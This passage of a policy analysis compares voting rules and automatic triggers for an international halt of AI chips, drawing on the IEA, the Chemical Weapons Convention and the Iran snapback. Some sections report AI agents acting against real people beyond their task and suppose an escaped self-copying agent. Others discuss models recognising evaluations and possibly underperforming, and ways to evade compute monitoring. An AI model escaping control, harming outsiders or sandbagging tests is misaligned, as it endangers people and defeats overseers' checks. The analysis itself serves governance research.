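The later draft gives the United States and China a veto each, so people who broadly agree about the danger have proposed opposite voting rules. The choice between the rules depends largely on whether the two leading powers would join a council that could outvote them. The fifteen-seat design assumes that fear of extinction would persuade them to join. Both drafts also allow Protective Actions, so a state that lost a vote on a halt might still attack the data center at issue.

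### A minority that can stop the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would let well under half the members order a halt. An international organization would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few secure facilities and supervise development there. The member states would hold a separate off-switch, which about 30% of them could trigger together. The 30% figure is illustrative, and the proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above 50%.

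Under an ordinary majority rule, a dangerous project can continue if half the members collude to protect it or decline to act. With a 30% trigger, more than 70% would have to decline. In a council of twenty, six votes would stop the chips, so keeping them running would take fifteen refusals. The two convinced governments in the four-country case would need four allies, compared with twelve under a two-thirds rule.

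The organization would have a range of penalties. For a minor violation, it could cut off a state's access to the most advanced models, and for a more serious one, its access to all advanced models. In the most serious cases, it could reduce the state's access to computing power in general. Heavier penalties would require approval from a larger share of members.

Under the proposal, a 30% minority can switch off chips but a severe penalty needs broad support, because the two serve different purposes. The off-switch is a safeguard for when the organization or most of its members fail to act. A halt can be brief and apply to everyone, whereas a penalty singles out one state and may last for years. In extreme cases, the proposal also allows a state that has the means to strike a facility by itself, so it would put the facilities far from cities.

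Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, warn that if the threshold is below half the votes, two groups with no members in common can both win. With a threshold of six on a council of twenty, six members could vote to stop the chips while six others voted to restart them. The rule therefore has to treat stopping and restarting differently, for example by letting six members start a halt but requiring eleven to end it early. A permission that lapses unless renewed does this automatically. If the chips need fifteen signatures to keep running, any six members can stop them by refusing to sign, and no other group of six can turn them back on.

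### How votes turn into voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the European Communities but no influence on any outcome (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). It had one of the seventeen votes, and a decision needed twelve. Its vote would have mattered only if the other members in favor had exactly eleven votes between them, which was impossible because each had either two or four.

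The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. To calculate it, list every possible group of members that might vote yes, and keep the groups with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. If ηᵢ is the number of groups to which member i is critical, its index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

If a council's five members hold 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 votes and the threshold is 51, every winning group must include the largest member, because the other four have only 50 votes between them. The largest member wins with any one or more of the others, which makes fifteen winning groups, and it is critical to all of them. Each of the others is critical only when it is the sole partner. The members are therefore critical to 15, 1, 1, 1 and 1 groups, so the largest has 15/19 of the power.

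At a threshold of 85, only four groups win. One contains all five members, and the other three each leave out one ten-vote member. The two largest members are critical to all four groups. Each ten-vote member is critical to the two groups that leave out a different ten-vote member, so the counts are now 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2.

| Member | Share of votes | Power at a threshold of 51 | Power at a threshold of 85 |
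|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 79% | 29% |
| Second largest | 20% | 5% | 29% |
| Each of the other three | 10% | 5% | 14% |

At a threshold of 51, the member with twenty votes has no more power than a member with ten. At 85, it has a veto, as the largest member does. The higher threshold spreads power more evenly but makes decisions harder to reach. Fifteen of the 32 possible combinations of votes (47%) are enough to adopt a halt at 51, but only four (12.5%) are enough at 85.

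The same method shows how much the fifteen-seat draft would differ from the Security Council. Rushdi and Rushdi calculated that each permanent member of the Council has 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member has 1.65%, so the ten elected members together have slightly less than one permanent member. With fifteen equal votes and no veto, each member would have 6.7%, and the ten elected members would together have two-thirds of the power. Rushdi and Rushdi also found that 848 of the Council's 32,768 possible combinations of votes adopt a resolution, or about 2.6%. (They left out abstentions, which make adoption easier.) With equal votes and a simple majority, half the combinations would adopt one.

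These figures reflect only the voting rules. The index is calculated as if every combination of votes were equally likely, which would be true if members decided independently and were as likely to vote yes as no. In a real emergency, allies would vote together, and many governments would wait to see what Washington or Beijing did.

### Votes in proportion to AI chips

Weighting votes by computing capacity would give the most influence to the states with the most chips, which would lose the most from a halt. But capacity is so concentrated that the United States would hold 72% of the votes, enough to adopt or block any proposal alone at a threshold of 51%, 60% or even 70%. Its share of voting power on the Banzhaf index would be 100%, and every other member's would be zero.

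A threshold of 85% would give countries other than the United States and China some influence. For simplicity, suppose those countries vote as six blocs with 3% each. A halt then needs the United States and at least 13 more percentage points, which can come from China and one bloc, or from five blocs without China. Of the 256 possible combinations of votes, 70 adopt a halt. All 70 would fail without the United States, 56 would fail without China, and six would fail without any given bloc. By this measure, the United States has about 43% of the power, China 35% and each bloc 4%.

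At an 85% threshold, China has no veto, but it has more than three times the power its 10% of the votes suggests, because a halt can pass without it only if nearly all the other blocs agree. The United States has a veto at that threshold. A compute-weighted council would therefore let the United States decide alone or, at higher thresholds, block a halt that everyone else supports.

The members would also argue about how to count. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share at 67% in 2024, measured by electrical capacity, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts it at about 75% in March 2025, measured by the performance of AI supercomputers. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their performance, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese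 news article on Epoch's data. Weighting votes by the number of chips instead of their performance would therefore nearly double China's votes.

It is also unclear which country should get the votes for a given chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it, since companies own data centers abroad and rent them out over the internet. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If votes followed ownership, the United States would gain votes for chips in other countries, although the host states would have to carry out the halt. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025. China would have to declare those chips to claim votes for them, which would help inspectors.

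Any figures the members agreed on would soon be out of date. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, the past year's chips make up 60% of all computing power sold so far, so a year-old register would miss more than half of the world's capacity. Forecasts for the end of the decade also disagree. Published construction plans give China about 5% of AI power capacity in 2030, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will own around 15% of global computing power by 2031.

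A worse problem is that allocating votes in proportion to chips rewards states for buying more chips, which would give members another reason to compete in the race the body is meant to restrain.

### The IMF and the Montreal Protocol

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has used weighted votes since the 1940s. Each of its 191 members gets a small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota. A member's quota is the money it must be ready to provide, and partly reflects the size of its economy. Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need half the votes, but some important ones need 85%. The United States, with 16.49%, is the only country that can block those decisions alone.

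The United States has held up reform from this position, if only by failing to act. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave China, India and other emerging economies more votes. It could not take effect without American acceptance, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015, which kept almost every other member waiting for five years. An 85% rule for chip halts would carry the same risk, and there would be far less time to spare.

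Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for every IMF member at different thresholds. At 50%, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, its index falls to 2.90%, the same as those of Japan, China and Germany, even though only the United States has a veto at that level. This happens because very few combinations of votes reach 85%, and most of those barely do, so losing any large member would put them below the threshold. The index measures how often a member is critical to a winning group. It does not show whether a member could block a decision when all the others agree, which is what a host state would want to know about a halt.

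Petróczy recommends a threshold of 58% or 59%, which brings each member's power closest to its share of the votes. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power and no veto. About a quarter of the possible combinations of votes would still pass. Founders of a chip council could use the same method to choose their threshold, which can change the balance of power as much as the voting weights can.

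The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a double majority if they have tried and failed to reach consensus. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. Under the original rule, a decision needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all parties' total consumption of the chemicals.

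The Montreal Protocol originally gave the most voting weight to the countries that consumed the most ozone-depleting chemicals, and so had the most to cut. Computing capacity would play the same role in a chip treaty. The parties dropped this weighting in 1990, when they were trying to bring in China and India. A decision now needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose limits on the other and no single country has a veto.

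A chip treaty could copy the later rule by requiring a halt to win a majority of the ten states with the most AI capacity and a majority of all the other members. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, the ten largest national markets would have 93% of the world's AI power capacity in 2030 if companies carry out their published plans. Six of those ten would have to agree, so states without chips could not shut down the world's data centers by themselves. The United States would have only one of the ten votes in its group, so it could be outvoted.

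The threshold in each group would need to be set carefully. Rushdi and Rushdi describe a family whose decisions need the approval of at least one of two parents and at least two of three children. Each child has more power than each parent (3/13 against 2/13) because the children's approval is harder to get. If a decision needed seven of ten votes among the host states but only a simple majority among all other states, the host states would gain power in the same way.

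The Montreal precedent doesn't show how a large country would react to losing a vote, because the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. Governments and industries also have time to prepare, since new limits normally take effect six months after the official notice, and manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals. A government that lost a vote on a chip halt would have perhaps an hour to comply and no substitute hardware to run its services on during the halt.

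### Population, budget shares or equal votes

Other weights would shift power away from the chip owners. The table compares four possibilities, using the UN's budget scale for 2025 to 2027 and recent population figures.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Who could block at two-thirds | Who could block at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | The United States alone | The United States alone |
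| Share of the UN budget | 22% | 20% | The United States and China together | Either of them alone |
| Population | 4% | 17% | China and India together | China or India alone |
| Equal votes for 193 states | 0.5% | 0.5% | Any 65 states | Any 29 states |

Weighting votes by population follows most directly from the argument that those who bear the risk should decide. It would also make the United States least likely to join, since China would have four times as many votes. Small states would object too, because a country like Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have almost no say.

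According to Petróczy's review of the literature, the fairest voting weights depend on whether people in the same country share interests. If their interests are unrelated, the weights should rise with the square root of population, so a country with four times as many people gets twice as many votes. If they all have the same interest, the answer depends on the aim. Votes in proportion to population maximize total welfare, while equal votes for each country do best at equalizing what individuals can expect. A halt is closer to the case of shared interests, because people in the same country mostly face the same danger and the same outage. The theory therefore leaves open whether to weight votes by population or give each country an equal vote.

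Weighting votes by UN budget shares is the easiest compromise. Governments already negotiate the UN scale every three years, and it gives the United States and China nearly equal weight. At a two-thirds threshold, neither could block a halt alone, but the two together could. This is probably the best way to get both to join without a formal veto. It would give India little weight, however, because India pays about 1% of the budget despite having almost 18% of the world's people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the UN scale to divide the agency's costs but gives every Council member an equal vote.

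None of these weights lets the majority enforce its vote against the United States. A boycott by Taiwan and the countries that supply key machines and memory could slow the delivery of new chips over months, but it could not switch off chips already in Texas.

### Votes cast for advantage

A government might vote for a halt because it wants a rival to fall behind. This worry is already affecting policy. After the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the international reaction focused mainly on concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI, and less on the model's dangerous capabilities, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, an analysis from Stanford's international studies institute (FSI). Supporters of a shared vote can argue that it would prevent any one government from having that control. But the episode also suggests that states will see almost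 any shutdown as a bid for power, even when the danger is real.

One remedy is to ban halts that name a country. The council could stop a kind of work, such as all training above a certain size, but only for every member at once, so a laboratory's foreign rivals would have to stop too. This restrains governments that have large AI projects. It does less to restrain a state without one, though that state would lose something if the halt reached the foreign data centers that run its banks and hospitals. A general rule is also not neutral if only one country is about to start a run of the forbidden size. And it is poorly suited to an escaped agent, because the sensible response is a narrow order against particular machines.

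Barring a state from voting on its own chips would stop it from shielding a project, but under compute weights it would let a rival block or make the decision. Without the American votes, China would have 10 of the remaining 28 points (36%), enough to block a two-thirds decision about American chips. Without the Chinese votes, the United States would have 72 of 90 points (80%) and could halt China's chips alone. Equal votes avoid this problem because removing one member barely changes the balance among the others. Rivals could still collude, as Aarne and Petrie warned about systems in which any k of n states can change the rules on a chip.

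Elected members are also open to pressure. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. Those seats carry little voting power. An elected seat on the fifteen-member council authorizing the halt would carry four times as much, and a great power that wanted a rival's chips shut down could afford to pay for that vote.

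Buying votes is cheaper if only 30% of them are needed to trigger a halt. If 193 states had equal votes, 58 could trigger one, and the UN's African group alone has 54 members. Nothing suggests that those governments would abuse the power, and many of them would lose services in a halt. But a government that wanted a halt for its own ends would need to win over only 58 states, rather than the 97 required for a simple majority. Drafters could weight votes by budget share, but then the United States and China would together hold 42% of the votes, and either could reach 30% with a few wealthy partners.

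The better defense is to limit what a minority can do. In a council of twenty, six members might be able to order a 72-hour halt, with fourteen votes needed to extend it. The rule would also have to prevent the same six from ordering another halt when the first ran out. If each member could join only one such order per incident, there could be at most three separate groups of six, and minorities could keep the chips off for no more than nine days in all. A host state could plan for that, but it would still have to accept that six governments could impose a halt on evidence the other fourteen found unconvincing. A low threshold will also produce more mistaken halts, even when every member votes honestly.

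## The case for automatic triggers agreed in advance

Supporters of automatic triggers want governments to agree, years ahead, on the conditions that justify a halt. When those conditions arose, the halt would begin without anyone having to win a vote, so there would be no votes to buy.

The main advantage of automatic triggers is that governments negotiate them before an incident. At that point, a government doesn't know whether it will one day host a dangerous AI system or border a country that does, so it has reason to look for a rule it could accept in either position. Once an incident begins, every government knows which position it is in and argues for its own interests. A great power could still refuse to sign, but after signing it could not use a veto to delay the response.

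A trigger also spares governments from accusing each other. A vote to halt another country's chips implies that its companies have lost control of something, and allies will hesitate to make that accusation on incomplete evidence. With a trigger, the halt starts without a vote once inspectors or monitoring equipment detect an agreed condition, and that country's leaders can tell voters they are following a rule they helped write. Banks and hospitals can also arrange backups if they know which events would stop their chips.

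The argument from timing is stronger for some trigger conditions than for others. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so governments negotiating a limit on training runs would have little doubt that American companies would reach it first. An escaped AI agent could appear almost anywhere with chips for rent, so governments could negotiate that trigger on more equal terms.

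Automatic rules differ in how much they leave to human judgment. Under a pure trigger, a measurement starts the halt without any human decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests, for example, that hardware could automatically shut down a large cluster of chips that exceeds an agreed limit. Under a certified trigger, an official or panel must first confirm that the agreed condition exists, but does not decide whether a halt is wise. An executive with discretion to declare an emergency would have much wider power. Under a reverse vote, the halt goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

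In the four-country case, a pure trigger would stop the rented chips as soon as monitors detected the unauthorized copies. With a certified trigger, inspectors would read the company's logs first, and the two doubting governments could dispute the inspectors' finding but not vote on it. With a reverse vote, the two convinced governments would not need to act, and the doubters could still win if they found enough allies.

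### Sharing oil after a 7% shortfall

Oil-importing governments built a system of this kind after the crisis of 1973–74. According to the official history of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a joint response to that crisis would have needed a unanimous decision in the OECD, the organization of industrial economies, so opposition made any effective response impossible. The IEA's founders therefore made its Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants, responsible for taking the first step.

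The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the amended text of the 1974 founding treaty, sets its main threshold at 7%. If the members as a group lose that share of their oil supply, measured against their recent consumption, or can reasonably expect to lose it, each must cut its consumption by 7% and share the available oil with the others. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If a single member's consumption would fall by more than 7%, that member bears the first 7% and the others make up the rest.

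The process starts when the Secretariat makes a "finding" that supplies have fallen, or will fall, by enough to trigger the measures. A committee of the members has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to stop the measures. If it doesn't, the members have 15 days to carry them out. According to the IEA's history, the whole process can take up to 24 days.

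Stopping the measures is hard. In the 2018 text, each of the 29 members has three general votes, and the members divide another 100 votes by oil consumption. The United States has 42 of those 100. To stop the group-wide measures, opponents need 60% of all 187 votes and at least 66 of the 87 general votes, which means 22 countries. Any eight countries, however small, can therefore keep the measures in place. So can the United States, Japan, Germany and any one other member, because together they hold just over 40% of the votes. The United States can't stop the measures or keep them in place alone. To stop measures under the single-country trigger, opponents need 26 of the 29 countries.

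The drafters also planned for a Secretariat that failed to act. Any member can request a finding, and if none comes within 72 hours, that member can take the matter to the Board, which can start the measures itself by an ordinary majority. The measures also lapse automatically once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, unless the Board votes by the same special majority to keep them. A chip treaty could copy this rule so that a host state would not have to win a vote to get its chips back.

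Even so, the IEA's history describes the system as "not altogether automatic." The Secretariat has to use judgment to forecast supply and estimate how much of it members have lost. In 1980, the agency's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, also told members that shortages caused by war, natural disasters or political cuts in exports were meant to count, but that strikes, ordinary market movements and shortages about to end were not. In 1981, the US government's audit office, the GAO, found data errors and misleading figures for emergency stocks, which it thought raised serious questions about whether the system could work.

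The compulsory sharing rules appear never to have taken effect. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IEA looked for a shortage that would justify emergency measures and found none. An Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990), called the 7% trigger arbitrary and too loosely measured, and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions since 1974, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in March 2026. Each time, the members made a new decision to release stocks. The agency had developed more flexible arrangements for this, which the IEA (2011) described as a supplement to the treaty's own mechanisms.

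The 2026 war in the Middle East was the closest thing to a real test. The IEA (2026) called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. By May, world output was 13.6 million barrels a day below its prewar level, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), a fall of about 13%. The treaty's 7% threshold applies to the members' supply, not the world's, so this doesn't prove that they had crossed it. But according to the agency's history, its emergency manual calls for assuming that members lose oil in proportion to the world when detailed data are missing. By that method, the members' loss would have been well above 7%.

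The members still decided for themselves. On March 11 all 32 of them agreed to release 400 million barrels (*IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that in October they agreed to speed up the release, with 100 million barrels still to come.

This record is awkward for supporters of triggers because the IEA expects consultations on a voluntary release to take a couple of days, which makes the vote faster than the automatic procedure. Supporters can answer that governments may be more willing to volunteer because a compulsory fallback exists, which is possible but hard to test. A chip halt is much more like the fallback than the voluntary release, because it would take something away from a government that might want to keep it. Nobody knows whether the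 IEA's members would have obeyed if the fallback had required them to give up something they wanted to keep.

### Inspections that three quarters must stop

A reverse vote can work much faster than the oil system's 24 days. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state that suspects a violation can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the request is in order and starts preparing the inspection at once. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, so the team can be travelling while the Council is still deciding.

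According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of all the Council's members, compared with two thirds for ordinary matters of substance. The Council has 41 members, so opponents need 31 votes, and eleven members can let an inspection proceed by not voting. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, opponents still need 31 votes but only 39 members can vote, so nine are enough to let the inspection proceed.

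Drafters who copied this rule for a chip halt would need to check whether the three quarters applies to all members or only to those entitled to vote. Suppose a council of twenty used the rule in the four-country case and barred all four host states from voting. If the three quarters applied to all members, opponents would need fifteen votes from the remaining sixteen, so any two members could keep the halt in place by not voting against it. If it applied only to members entitled to vote, opponents would need twelve votes, and it would take five members to keep the halt in place.

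After an inspection, the convention's Council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost. The inspected state may also shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. These protections are adequate for an inspection, which lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. They would do less for a country whose payment systems had gone down in a chip halt, since the accuser's share of the cost could be billions of dollars and it might not pay.

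No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though there have been occasions for one. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of its targets was a questionable choice.

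The voting rule favors the accuser so heavily that it can't be the reason for this reluctance. A more likely reason is that somebody has to make the accusation, show some evidence, and risk embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Under a reverse vote, the accuser doesn't need to win allies, but somebody still has to go first. For a chip treaty to keep the promise that nobody need accuse anybody, the request has to come from monitoring equipment or a technical inspectorate rather than a government.

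### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Security Council used a reverse vote to get around its own veto. Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. If a party to the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes this "snapback" as a mechanism that nobody can block.

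France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day period in late August 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. A week later, the same four voted to give Iran six more months, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to RFE/RL (2025). The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from September 27 and restored the website of the committee that oversees them.

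On paper, the mechanism worked as its drafters intended. But after the second vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that any snapback had happened or ever would, RFE/RL reported. He and his Chinese colleagues argued that the Europeans had failed to keep their own promises under the deal and had therefore lost the legal standing to invoke the resolution (Security Council Report, 2025). Both countries said they would go on trading with Iran, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

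The dispute was still going on nine months later. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Russia objected in June 2026 to the Council holding a meeting on the subject and lost the procedural vote eleven to two, with two abstentions. The US representative complained that two members were obstructing the sanctions committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat take over the reporting for the time being.

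The sanctions still hurt Iran because many other countries applied them. A chip halt is more exposed to this kind of defiance, because if Russia or China hosted the chips and declared the trigger invalid, no other country could carry out the order in its place. A treaty would therefore have to name someone who could rule on validity within hours, and it would be safer not to make a halt depend on the accuser's good behavior. The chemical weapons rule handles this better because the inspection goes ahead and the members argue about the accuser afterwards.

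### Training compute as a trigger

In all three precedents, the parties had a fairly clear idea of what they were looking for, whether missing oil, chemical weapons or breaches of a detailed nuclear deal. It is less clear what an AI trigger should measure.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed amount of computation. They chose computation because inspectors can count it, and because it accumulates before a model has acquired dangerous abilities. Tests for dangerous capabilities cover only dangers that someone has already imagined. They cite figures from regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that full speed would reach the 10²⁵ limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A rule that flagged the cluster first would give inspectors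 about a day to find out what it was doing.

The main difficulty, which Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, is that better methods let developers build the same model with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to build today would take a tenth of that in just over two years, and would fall below the old limit. They would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. When a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than any before it, the panel would lower the limit to match, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

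Evidence from December 2026 suggests that the margin would have to be very wide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of those models advanced the frontier. A trigger at 10²⁶ would have missed them. A trigger at 10²⁵ might have caught many of them, but Kaplan added that in many cases the company used considerably less than 10²⁶.

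backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because small clusters that nobody watches may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the models and not all, so the strongest ones may have used more. That is a fair reading, and it means that a fixed limit might still catch the leading model of the moment. It would be much less likely to catch the next developer to reach the same level.

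Each reduction in the limit brings more ordinary work under the rule, and someone has to approve it. If the members had to agree by consensus, a state whose companies had found more efficient methods could block every reduction, restoring the veto that the trigger was supposed to remove. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. But a panel with that power over a worldwide limit would decide which companies had to stop, and governments would fight over its membership.

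OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well the model can compress text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so a limit based on it would go out of date less quickly than one based on a count of operations. But Kaplan, who thinks loss is an excellent research tool, sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

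None of these measures would detect the escaped agent in the four-country case, whose developer finished training it long ago.

### Incidents and capability tests as triggers

A trigger for escaped agents has to be an incident, and a recent case shows how hard it would be for drafters to define one. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this was one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of the tests. It was able to resume most of the paused tests by October 1.

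If the treaty defined an incident as an agent acting against outsiders without its operator's approval, this one would have qualified, and chips in many countries would have stopped for a problem the institute dealt with by itself. A narrower definition might also require that the operator had lost the ability to stop the agent and that copies were running in at least two countries. That would exclude most incidents so far. But inspectors would need time to establish each extra fact, and an agent that copies itself every few minutes would keep spreading in the meantime.

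Certification by a panel fits this kind of trigger best, because somebody has to judge whether the logs are genuine and the agent is out of control. The inspectors could use the IEA's deadlines, shortened from days to hours. But they would depend heavily on the company for evidence, and a company that expected its report to shut down its own data centers would have a strong reason not to file it.

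Capability tests could give an earlier warning. The trigger might be a model that can copy itself to other machines, or help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever the size of its training run. Such a trigger tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But a test result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and AISI's evidence on that is discouraging. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

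The figure means that a model with a reason to underperform would usually have the opportunity. It doesn't show that models are hiding abilities, because an alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave rather than how much it can do, and a model that suspects a test may still do its best. Drafters can't solve this by counting a test as failed whenever the model suspects it, since that rule would have stopped this model almost every time. The problem is less severe for the plan to use broad tests to adjust the compute limit, because a panel could compare many models over several years and notice a result that didn't fit.

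### When chips need permission to keep running

A permission that expires is an automatic trigger, because the chips stop if nobody renews it. This changes who benefits from a demanding voting rule, as the example of a council with five equal members shows.

| Votes required | Members needed to block a stop order, leaving the chips on | Members needed to block a renewal, turning the chips off |
|---|---|---|
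| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 2 | 2 |
| Five of five | 1 | 1 |

A unanimity rule, which supporters of a veto recommend, has opposite effects depending on whether the council votes to stop chips or to keep them running. If the council issues stop orders, any one of the five members can block a halt that the other four want. If chips can run only while the council renews their permissions, any one member can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew, even if the other four object. Under this second system, a government that demanded a veto to protect its own data centers would have given every other member the power to shut them down.

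Such a switch is worth most to a member with few chips. If the chips earn the five members $2 billion a day in total and one member's share is 1%, that member loses $20 million a day by refusing to renew and costs the others $1.98 billion. It could demand a great deal for its signature, and do so again at the next renewal. If renewal required only four of the five votes, it would need another member to refuse with it.

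Absences can also affect the outcome, even under a simple majority. Suppose an attack on communications cuts off two of the five members. The remaining three would all have to agree to order a halt, but a single refusal would block a renewal and stop the chips. Supporters of a cautious system may prefer this, since chips that stop when governments lose contact can't help an attacker, but operators of hospitals that rely on those chips would probably disagree.

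A reverse vote would let drafters keep the chips' expiring operating permission without letting any single government stop the chips by withholding a signature. The permission would renew automatically unless four of the five members objected or a panel certified that an agreed trigger had occurred. Chips cut off from the renewal system would still stop, which is useful against theft and smuggling.

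### False, faked and evaded triggers

Purely automatic triggers do badly when there are many sites to monitor. If monitors check 1,000 data centers every hour, they make 8.76 million checks a year, and a false alarm in one check per million would cause about nine mistaken halts annually. Requiring two separate detectors to agree would almost eliminate these errors if the detectors failed independently, but they rarely would. If even 1% of the false alarms came from a fault that both detectors shared, such as the same software bug, a mistaken halt would still occur about every eleven years. That might be tolerable if a halt stopped one building for an hour, but not if it stopped every large cluster in the world.

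A rival could also set off a trigger on purpose. It might rent chips abroad through a front company and let the monitors catch it starting a training run above the limit, or it might plant false logs that seemed to show an escaped agent. Halts that apply to every member deter this somewhat, because the rival's own chips would stop too, but the deterrent is weak if the rival is far behind and would welcome a pause.

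Evasion is the most likely problem, since companies and governments would have years to study the rule. A developer could split a large run into several smaller ones or record training as ordinary service to customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could rent capacity in other jurisdictions to escape rules tied to a chip's location, and that smugglers could tamper with chips before anyone installs them in a secure enclosure. The board's remedies include records that are hard to falsify, power meters that detect tampering, protection for whistleblowers, and neutral data centers that rival states build and guard together. Expert estimates for the most ambitious form of verification, in which the chips themselves would verify what they were doing, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

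Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a more precise estimate for company records. Each company would log all its computing work by type, and outsiders would audit the logs. They concede that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that with extra measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check whether a company has moved a large part of its computing power away from making models more capable. It would work less well for a limit on single training runs, because a company that performs 10²⁷ operations a year could hide 6 × 10²⁵ of them within a 6% error, six times the 10²⁵ limit.

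The precedents suggest that human checks should increase with the size of the halt. A trigger alone could disconnect a single cluster for an hour while inspectors looked at it. Stopping a country's large clusters for three days could require a panel's certificate based on two unrelated sources, with a reverse vote held at the same time. If a trigger was faked, investigators could trace the front company and the members could make its government pay, as the chemical weapons rules allow for abusive requests. But by then, a rival that wanted only a three-day delay would have achieved it.

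## The case for an executive that acts first and is reviewed afterwards

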